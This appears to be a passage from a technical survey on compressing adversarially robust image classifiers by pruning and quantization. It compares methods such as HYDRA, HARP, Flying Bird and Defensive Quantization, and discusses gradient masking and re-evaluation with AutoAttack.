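$$\min_{m\in\{0,1\}^N}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta\odot m,\;x+\delta,\;y)\Big]\quad\text{with at most } k \text{ ones in } m$$

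where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. There are far too many masks to try them all, and a choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient. HYDRA therefore gives each weight an adjustable score:

1. Train the full network adversarially for 100 epochs.
2. Give every weight a starting score proportional to its own value, rescaled within each layer.
3. Freeze the weights and train only the scores for 20 epochs, using attacked images. The network makes its predictions with only the highest-scoring weights (by absolute value), but every score receives updates, so a weight that drops out can return.
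4. Delete the low-scoring weights and fine-tune the others adversarially for 100 epochs, starting from their trained values.

The table compares HYDRA with two simpler methods on VGG16. The full network has 51.9% robust accuracy under fifty-step PGD.

| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a compact network from scratch | 45.6% | 42.3% | 24.6% |
| Delete the smallest weights | 47.7% | 45.2% | 34.1% |
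| HYDRA | 49.5% | 48.7% | 41.7% |

HYDRA's advantage over deleting the smallest weights grows from 1.8 to 7.6 points as the network shrinks. HYDRA keeps many small weights and deletes some large ones, but it still depends on starting with scores based on weight size. With random starting scores, it did no better than training from scratch at 90% sparsity.

Gradient masking doesn't explain these results, because the full network and the 95% sparse one both fell by a similar amount from their PGD scores when tested with AutoAttack. The full network scored 48.3% under AutoAttack and the sparse one 44.8%. The sparse network therefore kept 93% of the full network's robust accuracy, with about 765,000 weights left.

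Sehwag and colleagues also applied the score search to a normally trained VGG16, which had 0% robust accuracy. Deleting half of its weights, without changing the others, raised robust accuracy to 43.5%. Choosing which weights to remove is therefore a form of training. This fits Kumar and colleagues' theory that the pattern of remaining weights can carry information about the training data.

### HARP: how much to remove from each layer

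HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer, which can ruin small layers. VGG16's first layer has only 1,728 weights, so at 99.9% sparsity about two of them would have to pass on the whole image. HARP, which Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, introduced, learns each layer's share together with the scores. It adds a penalty to the robust loss:

$$\gamma\,\max\Big\{\frac{\text{weights kept}}{\text{target number of weights}}-1,\;0\Big\}$$

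The penalty is zero once the network reaches its target size. The penalty's strength $\gamma$ starts low and rises in steps, so early training favours robustness and later training forces the network down to the target size. A lower limit on each layer's share prevents any layer from disappearing.

The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for networks with standard adversarial training. The perturbation limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

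| Network and dataset | Sparsity | Full network | HYDRA | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 99% | 45.30% | 40.89% | 45.58% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 45.30% | 23.97% | 34.32% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 90% | 28.79% | 19.88% | 22.57% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 99% | 28.79% | 10.09% | 11.24% |

At 99.9% sparsity, HARP's ResNet-18 has only about 11,000 weights left but still gets a third of the attacked images right. Pruning does much more damage on ImageNet, where HARP loses a fifth of the full network's robust accuracy at 90% sparsity and three fifths at 99%.

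HARP appears to lose nothing on CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity partly because the full network is weak. When Zhao and Wressnegger started with a more robust TRADES network, which scored 49.48%, the pruned network scored 45.53%, almost exactly the same as the one pruned from the weaker network. As in distillation, a more robust large network didn't produce a more robust small one.

Most of HARP's advantage over HYDRA at 99% sparsity comes from how it divides the remaining weights among layers. When Zhao and Wressnegger had HYDRA divide them using LAMP, a simple rule designed for ordinary pruning, ResNet-18's PGD accuracy rose from 45.84% to 50.07%, close to HARP's 50.36%. On ImageNet, however, using LAMP made HYDRA worse, so no simple rule seems to work everywhere.

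### Pruned networks and small ones trained from scratch

Ye and colleagues tested whether the large network is needed. They pruned whole filters, removing the same share from each layer, so every pruned network had the same shape as a small network they trained from scratch. Widths ranged from 1 to 16. In the ResNet experiments, width 16 is the standard ResNet-18, and width 1 has roughly 44,000 parameters.

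They pruned during adversarial training using ADMM, a method for optimizing under constraints. It works with two copies of the weights: $\theta$, which can take any values, and $z$, which always meets the sparsity limit. Each round trains $\theta$ to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-z+u\|^2$$

then sets $z$ to the nearest sparse version of $\theta+u$ and adds the remaining difference, $\theta-z$, to $u$. This pulls the two copies together, so the network can adapt before it loses the filters for good.

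The table gives robust accuracy under PGD. The pruned score is the best from up to four starting widths. LeNet is a small, older type of image classifier.

| Dataset and network | Width | Trained from scratch | Pruned from a wider network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 1 | 11.35% | 92.16% | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 1 | 10.00% | 32.41% | 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 2 | 33.29% | 35.55% | 2.3 |
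| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 1 | 34.40% | 38.01% | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 2 | 42.45% | 43.17% | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 4 | 44.99% | 47.19% | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 8 | 47.28% | 48.00% | 0.7 |

The first row helps explain why Mądry and colleagues' tiny MNIST networks gave the same answer for every digit. Ye and colleagues saw the same collapse, and they tried seven ways of initializing the weights, which rarely prevented it. But a pruned network of the same shape reached 92.16%, so the small network could represent a robust classifier that training from scratch failed to find.

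For networks that train successfully from scratch, pruning brings a much smaller gain, at most 3.6 points in this table. Choosing the best of several starting widths slightly exaggerates this gain. Starting with the largest network wasn't always best. The MNIST network of width 1 scored 92.16% when pruned from width 8 but 87.79% when pruned from width 16.

### Robust lottery tickets

Ye and colleagues concluded that compact robust networks have to come from pruning a large network during training. The lottery ticket hypothesis suggests otherwise, proposing that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork, called a winning ticket, that can match the full network when trained alone from its initial weights. If this also holds for adversarial training, the large network is useful mainly for finding the ticket.

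Ye and colleagues tested this by giving small MNIST networks starting weights from larger ones. Six of the ten combinations collapsed to 11.35% accuracy. But a network of width 2, which had failed to train from scratch, reached 90.19% with weights from a network of width 8, so the test didn't clearly refute the idea.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) reported in *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training* that winning tickets exist under adversarial training. They trained a network, deleted the smallest 80% of its weights, returned the others to their starting values and trained again. A low learning rate in the first round helped them find tickets that trained quickly. For WideResNet-34-10, the whole process took up to 49% less time than ordinary adversarial training. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) also found robust tickets, but concluded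 that they need more capacity than tickets for normal training.

These results are compatible. A fifth of WideResNet-34-10 is about 9 million weights, and Li and colleagues could choose which individual weights to keep. Ye and colleagues removed whole filters from tiny networks.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, ran a better-controlled test on CIFAR-10, comparing sparse ResNet-18s with a small dense network that had the same number of parameters. Their Robust Bird method finds a ticket from a few epochs of normal training and then trains it adversarially. Flying Bird starts with a random sparse pattern and changes it during adversarial training. Every 2,000 steps, it deletes the smallest weights and adds the missing connections with the largest gradients. Flying Bird+ also adjusts the sparsity, deleting more weights when the network starts to overfit and adding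 some when progress stalls.

The table gives accuracy under twenty-step PGD at a nominal sparsity of 90%.

| Network | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ResNet-18 | 51.10% | 43.61% | 7.49 |
| Small dense network | 46.81% | 45.48% | 1.33 |
| Random pruning | 47.09% | 44.97% | 2.12 |
| Random pruning with planned layer shares | 49.74% | 48.05% | 1.69 |
| Robust Bird | 49.09% | 46.56% | 2.53 |
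| Flying Bird | 50.97% | 48.10% | 2.87 |
| Flying Bird+ | 50.88% | 49.27% | 1.61 |

Robust Bird's ticket scores 2.3 points above the small dense network but 2.0 points below the full ResNet-18, so it isn't a winning ticket in the strict sense. Flying Bird comes within 0.2 points of the full network without first training a full network. This is evidence against Ye and colleagues' broader conclusion, at least for a network as large as ResNet-18.

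The number of weights kept in each layer matters here too. Pruning at random, but with a planned number of weights kept in each layer, recovers most of the difference between plain random pruning and Flying Bird. The comparison with the small dense network is less even than it looks, because Flying Bird's network has the same number of parameters but does almost six times as much arithmetic per image.

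### Sparsity and robust overfitting

The same experiment shows that sparse networks are less prone to robust overfitting. The full ResNet-18 lost 7.49 points of robust accuracy between its best and final checkpoints, while the sparse Flying Bird+ network lost only 1.61. The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images was 38.8 points for the full network and 15.2 for the sparse one. A network with fewer weights probably has less capacity to memorize the hard training images that drive overfitting.

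The small dense network hardly overfitted either, so sparsity isn't the only way to get this benefit. The advantage of a good sparse pattern is that it limits overfitting with little loss of peak robustness. Stopping training at the best checkpoint removes the benefit of 90% sparsity, since Flying Bird+ is then 0.2 points less robust than the full network. At 80% sparsity it is 0.6 points more robust, a difference small enough to be noise. The effect on overfitting also varies with the method and architecture. On VGG-16 at 80% sparsity, Robust Bird overfitted slightly more than the full network.

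Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, note that experiments on compression and robustness have given contradictory results. Some of the confusion may come from studies that prune networks for other purposes and then attack them. In *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026), for example, networks with 80% of their weights removed resisted attacks better than unpruned ones at nearly every attack strength. But that method chooses weights for handling unfamiliar kinds of images, so its result is weak evidence about how pruning affects an adversarially trained network.

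### Re-evaluation under one attack

Different papers use different starting networks, sparsities and attacks, so their scores are hard to compare. In *Adversarial Pruning* (2024), Piras, Pintor and colleagues surveyed 26 methods and retested those with usable code. They pruned the same architectures to the same sparsities and attacked every pruned network with AutoAttack at 8/255.

The first table shows ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after single-weight pruning. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. R-ADMM is Ye and colleagues' method, and TwinRep trains each weight as the product of two numbers, which pushes many weights towards zero. A dash means the method doesn't start from a separately trained full network.

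| Method | Full network | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.38 / 45.40 | 83.38 / 45.69 | 83.11 / 45.50 |
| Flying Bird | – | 80.69 / 46.49 | 77.42 / 46.10 | 75.40 / 42.02 |
| HYDRA | 79.28 / 46.92 | 76.74 / 43.34 | 76.16 / 42.45 | 72.21 / 38.80 |
| R-ADMM | 79.06 / 44.42 | 80.54 / 43.68 | 79.33 / 42.56 | 71.17 / 37.21 |
| Robust Bird | – | 78.16 / 43.35 | 79.27 / 44.60 | 69.36 / 37.08 |
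| TwinRep | – | 76.37 / 42.93 | 73.19 / 41.47 | 64.97 / 36.10 |

At 99% sparsity, HARP retains 92% of its robustness, compared with 84% for R-ADMM and 83% for HYDRA. HARP loses about four points by 90% sparsity and then nothing more up to 99%, which is odd if a shortage of weights causes the loss. Its clean accuracy also rises by about two points. The full network's scores match those of the TRADES network in Zhao and Wressnegger's paper, while the pruned scores look more like those of standard adversarial training. Part of the apparent loss may therefore come from a change in the training method.

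Piras and colleagues also tried simply deleting the smallest weights. At 99% sparsity, robust accuracy was 30.04% when every layer lost the same share of its weights and 36.98% when LAMP set each layer's share. With LAMP's shares, this simple method nearly matched R-ADMM and beat TwinRep.

The second table shows the results of removing whole filters. Each filter produces one channel for the next layer, so removing a filter also removes its channel.

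| Method | 50% sparsity | 75% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwinRep | 79.90 / 45.58 | 79.37 / 45.21 | 78.41 / 44.30 |
| HARP | 77.38 / 42.73 | 80.06 / 42.09 | 77.88 / 41.59 |
| R-ADMM | 79.27 / 42.68 | 78.81 / 40.79 | 70.53 / 37.30 |

At 90% sparsity, removing channels instead of single weights lowers HARP's result by 3.8 points and R-ADMM's by 6.4. TwinRep does slightly better with channel removal, while HYDRA does much worse. In Sehwag and colleagues' own experiments, removing half of VGG16's filters reduced its PGD accuracy from about 51% to 38.0%, and removing 90% reduced it to 16.7%.

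The ranking also depends on the size of the perturbation. For single-weight pruning, Piras and colleagues found that HARP was the most robust against small perturbations, Flying Bird against those around 8/255, and HYDRA against larger ones.

*S2AP* (2025) searches for scores that keep the robust loss low even if the scores shift slightly. It reports higher robust accuracy than the methods it modified at every sparsity tested on CIFAR-10, and extends robust pruning to vision transformers, a different family of image classifiers.

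### Published claims that shrank

Many of the published robustness scores came from PGD, and Piras and colleagues got lower scores with AutoAttack. At 90% sparsity on ResNet-18, TwinRep's score fell from 49.30% to 42.93%, Robust Bird's from 49.09% to 43.35%, and Flying Bird's from 50.97% to 46.49%. Ye and colleagues had reported 47% for R-ADMM at 93.75% sparsity, but it scored only 43.68% at 90% sparsity, even though more of its weights remained.

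These drops make pruning look worse than it is, because the change of attack also lowers the full networks' scores. The drops for TwinRep and Robust Bird are somewhat larger than the usual two to five points, and could also reflect differences in the new training runs.

Failures to reproduce results are more worrying. When Piras and colleagues reran two other methods on CIFAR-10, MAD scored about 5 points below its published result and RST about 15 points below. They invited the MAD and RST groups to submit their original networks, so the cause of the gaps may lie in the new runs.

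The largest correction was to ANP-VS, a channel-pruning method with a reported robust accuracy of 56.21% for VGG16. Zhao and Wressnegger found that its code rescaled images to mean 0 and variance 1, but then clipped the attacked images to values between 0 and 1. This weakened the attack used in the evaluation. When they scaled the images correctly and retrained the network, its robust accuracy was 31.10%.

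### Speed and starting networks

A ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity has about 112,000 weights left. Storing them at 32 bits each takes 0.45 MB, and recording their positions takes at least another 0.1 MB, while the full network takes 45 MB. The speedup is much less certain because fully exploiting scattered zeros requires dedicated hardware, as Piras and colleagues point out.

Operation counts don't show how much faster a pruned network runs, because they assume that the hardware skips every zero. Even if it did, speed would improve less than storage. Flying Bird removes 90% of ResNet-18's weights but only 82% of its arithmetic. Each weight in the early layers is used in more operations than a weight in the later layers, because the network applies it at more positions in the image, and good pruning methods often keep a larger share of the early weights. Removing channels saves time on ordinary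 hardware, but only a timing test on the target device would show how much.

These experiments also don't show how well the most robust networks would survive pruning. None of the unpruned networks in the benchmark reaches 50% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, whereas the best distillation teacher scores 73.71%. That teacher has 366 million parameters, so pruning it to ResNet-18's size would remove about 97% of its weights. HARP can remove that share from a ResNet-18 with little harm, but the teacher's last 20 points of robustness may depend on the weights that pruning would delete.

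## Quantization experiments: storing a robust network in fewer bits

An adversarially trained network seems to lose almost no robust accuracy when it stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, and about five to eight percentage points when it stores each weight in a single bit. Much of the extra robustness that several papers attributed to low precision disappeared under better attacks.

### Rounding, and training through it

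Uniform quantization divides a range of values into equal steps and rounds each value to the nearest level. With $b$ bits there are $2^b$ levels. For values between 0 and 6, the step $s$ and the rounded value $Q(x)$ are

$$s = \frac{6}{2^b-1}, \qquad Q(x) = s\cdot\mathrm{round}(x/s)$$

At 2 bits the levels are 0, 2, 4 and 6, so 2.1 and 2.9 both become 2, while 3.1 becomes 4. At 8 bits the step between levels is 0.024, so rounding moves a value by at most 0.012. A 1-bit weight is usually either −1 or +1.

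Engineers can round the weights, the activations (the values that each layer passes to the next), or both. Rounding the weights saves storage, and rounding the activations as well lets suitable hardware compute with small integers.

Rounding a finished network is simple. Simulating the rounding during training, or quantization-aware training, is harder because the graph of $Q$ is a staircase. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent gets no signal. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimate:

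$$y = x + \mathrm{stopgrad}\big[Q(x)-x\big]$$

In the forward pass, $y$ equals $Q(x)$. When computing gradients, the software treats the bracketed term as a constant, so the slope of $y$ with respect to $x$ is 1. For example, an activation of 2.9 becomes 2 in the forward pass, but its gradient is computed as if raising the activation slightly would raise the output by the same amount.

Quantization-aware adversarial training puts the rounding inside the usual min-max problem:

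$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(Q(\theta),\,x+\delta,\,y\big)\Big]$$

Each training step has three parts:

1. Round a full-precision copy of the weights, $\theta$.
2. Attack the rounded network with PGD, using straight-through slopes wherever the gradient passes through a rounding step.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images and update the full-precision copy.

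Small updates build up in the copy until a weight crosses to the next level. After training, only the rounded weights go onto the device.

### Small changes vanish and large ones grow

Rounding can help or hurt a network under attack. For example, if a 2-bit format rounds a value to the nearer of 2 and 4, a change from 2.1 to 2.9 disappears, but a change from 2.9 to 3.1 becomes a change from 2 to 4, which is ten times as large.

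Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, fed 128 CIFAR-10 images and attacked versions of the same images to a normally trained WideResNet-28-10, then compared the activations after the first convolutional layer. Rounding the activations to 3 bits brought the two sets closer together when the attack was weak, but pushed them further apart when the attack changed colour values by more than about 3 out of 255.

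The difference between clean and attacked activations also grew from layer to layer, and it grew faster with fewer bits. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so small magnifications can compound quickly. If each of 28 layers enlarged a change by 10%, the change would grow by a factor of about 14. A perturbation that starts out smaller than one quantization step, which rounding could remove, can therefore span several steps in a later layer.

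Under a one-step attack at 8/255, the full-precision network had 39.3% accuracy. This fell to 30.2% with 5-bit activations and 19.0% with 4-bit activations, although clean accuracy fell by less than a point. Much weaker attacks can give the opposite result. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) limited the attack to 1/255 and found that 2-bit activations raised a normally trained network's accuracy under PGD by 33.47 points, while 2-bit weights raised it by only 7.31 points.

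This helps explain why papers disagree about whether quantization improves robustness. But the effect matters little at the usual limit of 8/255, where Li and colleagues' normally trained networks had almost no robust accuracy at any precision.

### Defensive Quantization

Lin and colleagues' remedy was to stop the perturbation from growing, so that it would stay small enough for rounding to absorb. They added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

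$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_l \big\|W_l^{\top}W_l - I\big\|^2$$

Here $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. If $W_l^{\top}W_l = I$, the layer preserves Euclidean distances, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The penalty pushes every layer towards this condition, which takes much less computation than calculating each layer's constant exactly.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The networks with Defensive Quantization have 1-bit activations, and the others have full precision. For the last column, Lin and colleagues made the adversarial examples on a separately trained VGG-16.

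| Training | One-step attack | PGD | PGD examples from another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 39% | 1% | 64% |
| Normal, with Defensive Quantization | 53% | 4% | 50% |
| Adversarial | 46% | 44% | 83% |
| Adversarial, with Defensive Quantization | 53% | 50% | 86% |

The main published comparisons use the one-step attack, which makes the method look much stronger than it is. Without adversarial training, the method gains 14 points under the one-step attack but only 3 under PGD. On examples made on another network, it lowered the normally trained network's accuracy by 14 points, although Lin and colleagues write that it consistently improves resistance to such examples.

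The 6-point gain with adversarial training is more interesting, but it was measured against a fairly weak version of PGD, with ten steps of 1/255, and the paper predates AutoAttack. The gain also combines the effects of the penalty and the rounding. In a separate test with a one-step attack and a slightly weaker penalty, the penalty alone raised a full-precision network's accuracy from 39.3% to 49.1%, and quantizing to the best bit width raised it only to 51.8%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from limiting the growth of perturbations, which doesn't require low precision.

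Lin and colleagues rounded the activations, which a device recomputes for every image. Their experiments don't show how much robustness survives when the stored weights lose precision.

### Why binary networks looked robust

An early paper, *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017), suggested that binary networks, whose weights are all −1 or +1, resist attacks without any adversarial training.

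*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) showed that this kind of robustness can be an illusion. Gupta and Ajanthan attacked normally trained CIFAR-10 networks with twenty-step PGD at 8/255. A full-precision ResNet-18 had 0% accuracy under attack, while one with 1-bit weights had 26.98%. A VGG-16 with 1-bit weights and activations had 78.01%, higher than any adversarially trained network of the time.

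Two checks suggested gradient masking. Giving PGD more steps didn't make it more successful, and examples made on a full-precision network fooled the binary network more often than direct attacks did. A third check, increasing the perturbation limit, showed nothing unusual and would have missed the problem on its own.

The cause was partly the overconfidence that Croce and Hein had identified, which rescaling the scores can undo. If the correct class's raw score is 40 higher than those of the other nine classes, its probability rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient can become zero. Dividing all the scores by ten reduces the lead to 4 and the probability to 86%, which gives the attack a nonzero gradient to follow. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so an entry hinders the attack only if it is exactly zero.

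Gupta and Ajanthan multiplied the scores by a factor $\beta$ and tried two ways of choosing it. One sets $\beta$ so that the network, on average, neither enlarges nor shrinks signals passing through it, then lowers $\beta$ if the correct class's probability is still too close to 1. The other sets $\beta$ to the value at which the gradient responds most strongly to small changes in the image. With either choice, PGD reduced all five of their CIFAR-10 networks with 1-bit weights to 0%. The VGG-16 that had scored 78.01% fell to 0.02% or less.

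The factor has to suit the network. When Gupta and Ajanthan fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 for an adversarially trained binary network, the attack became weaker, and accuracy rose from 41.29% to 54.24%.

An attack can also avoid using gradients. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) treats the search for an adversarial example as a combinatorial problem, which suits networks whose units take only two values. But its experiments covered only small networks on simple images, and Gupta and Ajanthan point out that the method doesn't scale to larger networks.

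Masking can appear even after adversarial training. Lin and colleagues re-ran a published defence that passes activations through tanh, an S-shaped function that is nearly flat at both ends, and then rounds them to 2 bits. Their ResNet-18 scored 71.03% under a direct PGD attack, compared with 50.51% for the full-precision version. The 2-bit network scored lower, 61.57%, on examples made on another network, which was a sign of masking. The full-precision version scored 65.58% on such examples. When the researchers replaced tanh with ReLU6, which clips values to between 0 and 6, the network scored 48.90% under the direct attack and the sign of masking disappeared.

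AutoAttack can also change the ranking of rounding methods. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models* (2023) found that LSQ, a method that learns its step sizes during training, did better under one-step and PGD attacks but was vulnerable to AutoAttack.

### Robust accuracy at each bit width

The table shows how much robust accuracy adversarially trained networks keep on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255. The ResNet-20 results come from Li and colleagues, who rounded both weights and activations. ResNet-20 is a very small network, with roughly 270,000 parameters. "Failed" means the network didn't converge.

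| Network and method | 32 bits | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, rounded after training | 46.43% | 46.58% | 47.74% | 47.84% | Failed | – |
| ResNet-20, quantization-aware, from robust weights | 46.34% | 47.36% | 47.57% | 48.48% | Failed | – |
| ResNet-20, quantization-aware, from random weights | 46.83% | 46.79% | 46.48% | 45.83% | Failed | – |
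| ResNet-18, activations only (Lin and colleagues) | 50.51% | – | – | – | 48.90% | – |
| ResNet-18, weights only (Gupta and Ajanthan) | 47.17% | – | – | – | – | 39.34–42.14% |

Every row except the last gives PGD scores. AutoAttack scores for one robust network at several bit widths are hard to find, even among papers from 2025 and 2026. Gupta and Ajanthan didn't run the full AutoAttack ensemble either, but they tried several strong attacks, and their row gives the lowest score for each network.

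At 8 bits, both ways of quantizing a robust ResNet-20 give about the same robust accuracy as full precision. The 4-bit scores are harder to trust because robust accuracy rises as precision falls in two of the three ResNet-20 rows, although Li and colleagues write that rounding after training lowers it. The rises are only one or two points and could be noise or mild gradient masking.

Another of their experiments gives more reason for suspicion. They started quantization-aware adversarial training from normally trained weights, and the network's robust accuracy was 37.14% at 6 bits but 50.29% at 4 bits, even though its clean accuracy was lower at 4 bits. Going from 6 bits to 4 is unlikely to make a network 13 points more robust. AutoAttack would be a better test of whether 4 bits are enough.

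The results for 1-bit weights are more convincing. Gupta and Ajanthan adversarially trained ResNet-18s using three methods of binarizing the weights. These networks kept 83% to 89% of the full-precision network's robust accuracy, with weights that take up about 1.4 MB instead of 45 MB. They tested one of the networks with Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Its accuracy was 46.67%, six points higher than under their best gradient attack, so there was no sign of the gradient masking that had protected the normally trained networks.

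Rounding weights also seems to do less damage than capacity theory might suggest. In the law of robustness for finite sets of classifiers, a network's capacity depends on its total number of bits, which fell here by a factor of 32. However, a ResNet-18 trained on 50,000 images may not use much of its capacity, as the distillation results also suggest.

Fine-tuning a robust network on clean images can reduce its robustness far more than rounding does. When Li and colleagues did this for 60 epochs with simulated 8-bit arithmetic, robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. The same fine-tuning at full precision reduced it to 0.00%, so low precision wasn't the cause. Clean accuracy rose to about 90%, so checking only clean accuracy would have hidden the loss of robustness.

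Adversarial fine-tuning prevents this. *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that compressed networks fine-tuned on attacked images can become about as robust as adversarially trained ones. However, Li and colleagues estimate that generating the attacked images with seven-step PGD makes each epoch take about seven times as long.

They also tried a less computationally demanding approach, in which the quantized network learns from a robust one without attacks during training. At 6 bits it scored 48.50% with all the training images and 47.93% with 1% of them. At 4 bits the scores were 45.10% and 43.42%. These are also PGD scores, but they suggest that transferring robustness to a copy with slightly lower precision requires little data if the copy starts from robust weights.

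Giving every layer the same number of bits may be wasteful. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) found that rounding weights reduced accuracy more in adversarially trained networks than in other networks. Giving a few selected layers extra bits recovered much of the lost robustness. Pruning methods similarly benefit from choosing how many weights to keep in each layer.

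Training can also prepare a network for quantization without simulating the rounding exactly. Rounding to the nearest level moves each weight by at most half a step, so *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) trains networks to tolerate the worst combination of weight shifts of up to $\eta$ each. It aims for high certified accuracy, the share of images for which a proof shows that no permitted attack can succeed. A network trained with a small $\eta$ does well at full precision but loses accuracy quickly after quantization, while a large $\eta$ makes it more stable but less accurate at full precision.

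Tests on hardware are rarer than simulations. *AERIAL* (2026) tested networks that classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity. One had 22.83% accuracy under PGD at full precision, 22.57% when rounded to 8 bits after training, and 22.52% with quantization-aware training. Adversarial examples made at one precision worked almost equally well at the other, so masking probably doesn't explain why the 8-bit networks kept their accuracy. When the paper ran 8-bit networks on a small Nvidia computer instead of simulating them, accuracy under attack changed by only 0.2 percentage points. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites experiments on small devices in which 8-bit networks resisted some attacks better than full-precision ones, but notes that those attacks weren't designed for such hardware.

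*MixAT* (2025) found that attacks succeeded less often against language models adversarially trained with 4-bit quantization than against those trained without it. These attacks change the text of a prompt, so the result is not directly comparable with results for images.

### Switching precision at random

Some defences use several precisions at once. EMPIR took a majority vote of three CIFAR-10 networks, one at full precision and two with 2-bit activations. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) argued that EMPIR's apparent robustness might come from masked gradients, and attacked the whole ensemble. According to Gupta and Ajanthan, a minor change to the attack's loss was enough to defeat EMPIR.

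In *Double-Win Quant* (2021), Fu and colleagues proposed a single network that changes precision at random. They had noticed that when they rounded an adversarially trained network to several bit widths, examples that fooled it at one often failed at another. Their method samples a bit width at each training step and attacks the network at that precision. After training, it samples a new bit width for each prediction, so the attacker doesn't know which precision the network will use. They reported that this made quantized networks much more robust than full-precision ones.

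In 2022, Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense*, retested the method and found that much of its advantage depended on when the attack stopped. Originally, the attack ended as soon as the network misclassified an image at whatever precision it happened to be using. Such an image has only just crossed the decision boundary for one precision, so the network may well classify it correctly at the next. Dong and colleagues ran all twenty steps instead:

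| Network, CIFAR-10 | PGD, stopped early | PGD, all twenty steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 65.77% | 52.18% | 49.70% |
| WideResNet with 32 layers | 66.75% | 53.96% | 53.30% |

The AutoAttack scores are close to those of TRADES networks that always use full precision, which were 49.23% for Zi and colleagues' ResNet-18 and 53.08% for a WideResNet-34-10. Dong and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, but they used the official code for the ResNet-18 and the published weights for the WideResNet.

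Even AutoAttack may overstate the robustness of a network that behaves randomly. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) studied defences that choose one of several networks at random for each prediction. They proved that the standard attack on these defences, which follows the gradient of the average loss, can miss adversarial examples.

Suppose the attacker can move an image by a Euclidean distance of 1. One of the two networks changes its answer if the image moves 0.9 to the right, and the other does if it moves 0.9 upwards. Moving the image 1 in either direction fools one network, so the defence fails half the time. The average gradient points diagonally, and a diagonal move of 1 shifts the image only 0.71 in each direction, which fools neither network.

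Their attack goes through the networks one at a time and accepts a change only if it doesn't raise the average accuracy. A random pair of networks had seemed about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network under ordinary attacks, but it was less robust under the new one. The size of the effect could differ for Double-Win Quant, which uses one set of weights at several precisions rather than separately trained networks.

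Random switching also saves less storage than a fixed low precision, because the device has to store the weights at the highest precision it might use.

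## Comparing the three routes at the same budget

No published study appears to have compressed one robust network by all three routes to the same size and tested the results with AutoAttack. The closest comparisons suggest that storing weights in 8 bits is the easiest way to reduce memory use and distilling into a smaller architecture is the most reliable way to reduce computation. Pruning can reduce both, but the speedup depends heavily on the hardware.

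### Storage and arithmetic

Pruning 95% of WideResNet-34-10's weights leaves 2.3 million, as many as MobileNetV2 has. They take up 9.2 MB at 32 bits each, but the device also has to store their positions in the network. A map with one bit for every original weight adds 5.8 MB, and even an optimal encoding of the positions would add 1.7 MB. If the remaining weights are stored at 8 bits each, the map is more than twice as large as the weights.

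| Network | Storage | Multiply-adds per image |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, 32 bits | 185 MB | 13.3 billion |
| WideResNet-34-10, 8 bits | 46 MB | 13.3 billion |
| The same, 95% pruned, 32 bits | 11–15 MB | 0.67 to 13.3 billion |
| The same, 95% pruned, 8 bits | 4–8 MB | 0.67 to 13.3 billion |
| MobileNetV2, 32 bits | 9 MB | 0.19 billion |
| MobileNetV2, 8 bits | 2.3 MB | 0.19 billion |

The lower figure for the pruned network assumes that every layer loses 95% of its weights and that the hardware skips every zero. Even then, the network does 3.6 times as much arithmetic as MobileNetV2. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) also notes that scattered weights make memory access irregular. This can use up some of the time saved.

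A small device also needs working memory for layer outputs. Some layers of WideResNet-34-10 output 160 channels of 32 by 32 values, which take 655 KB at 32 bits. Using 8-bit activations reduces this to 164 KB, while deleting scattered weights doesn't change it.

### Measured speed

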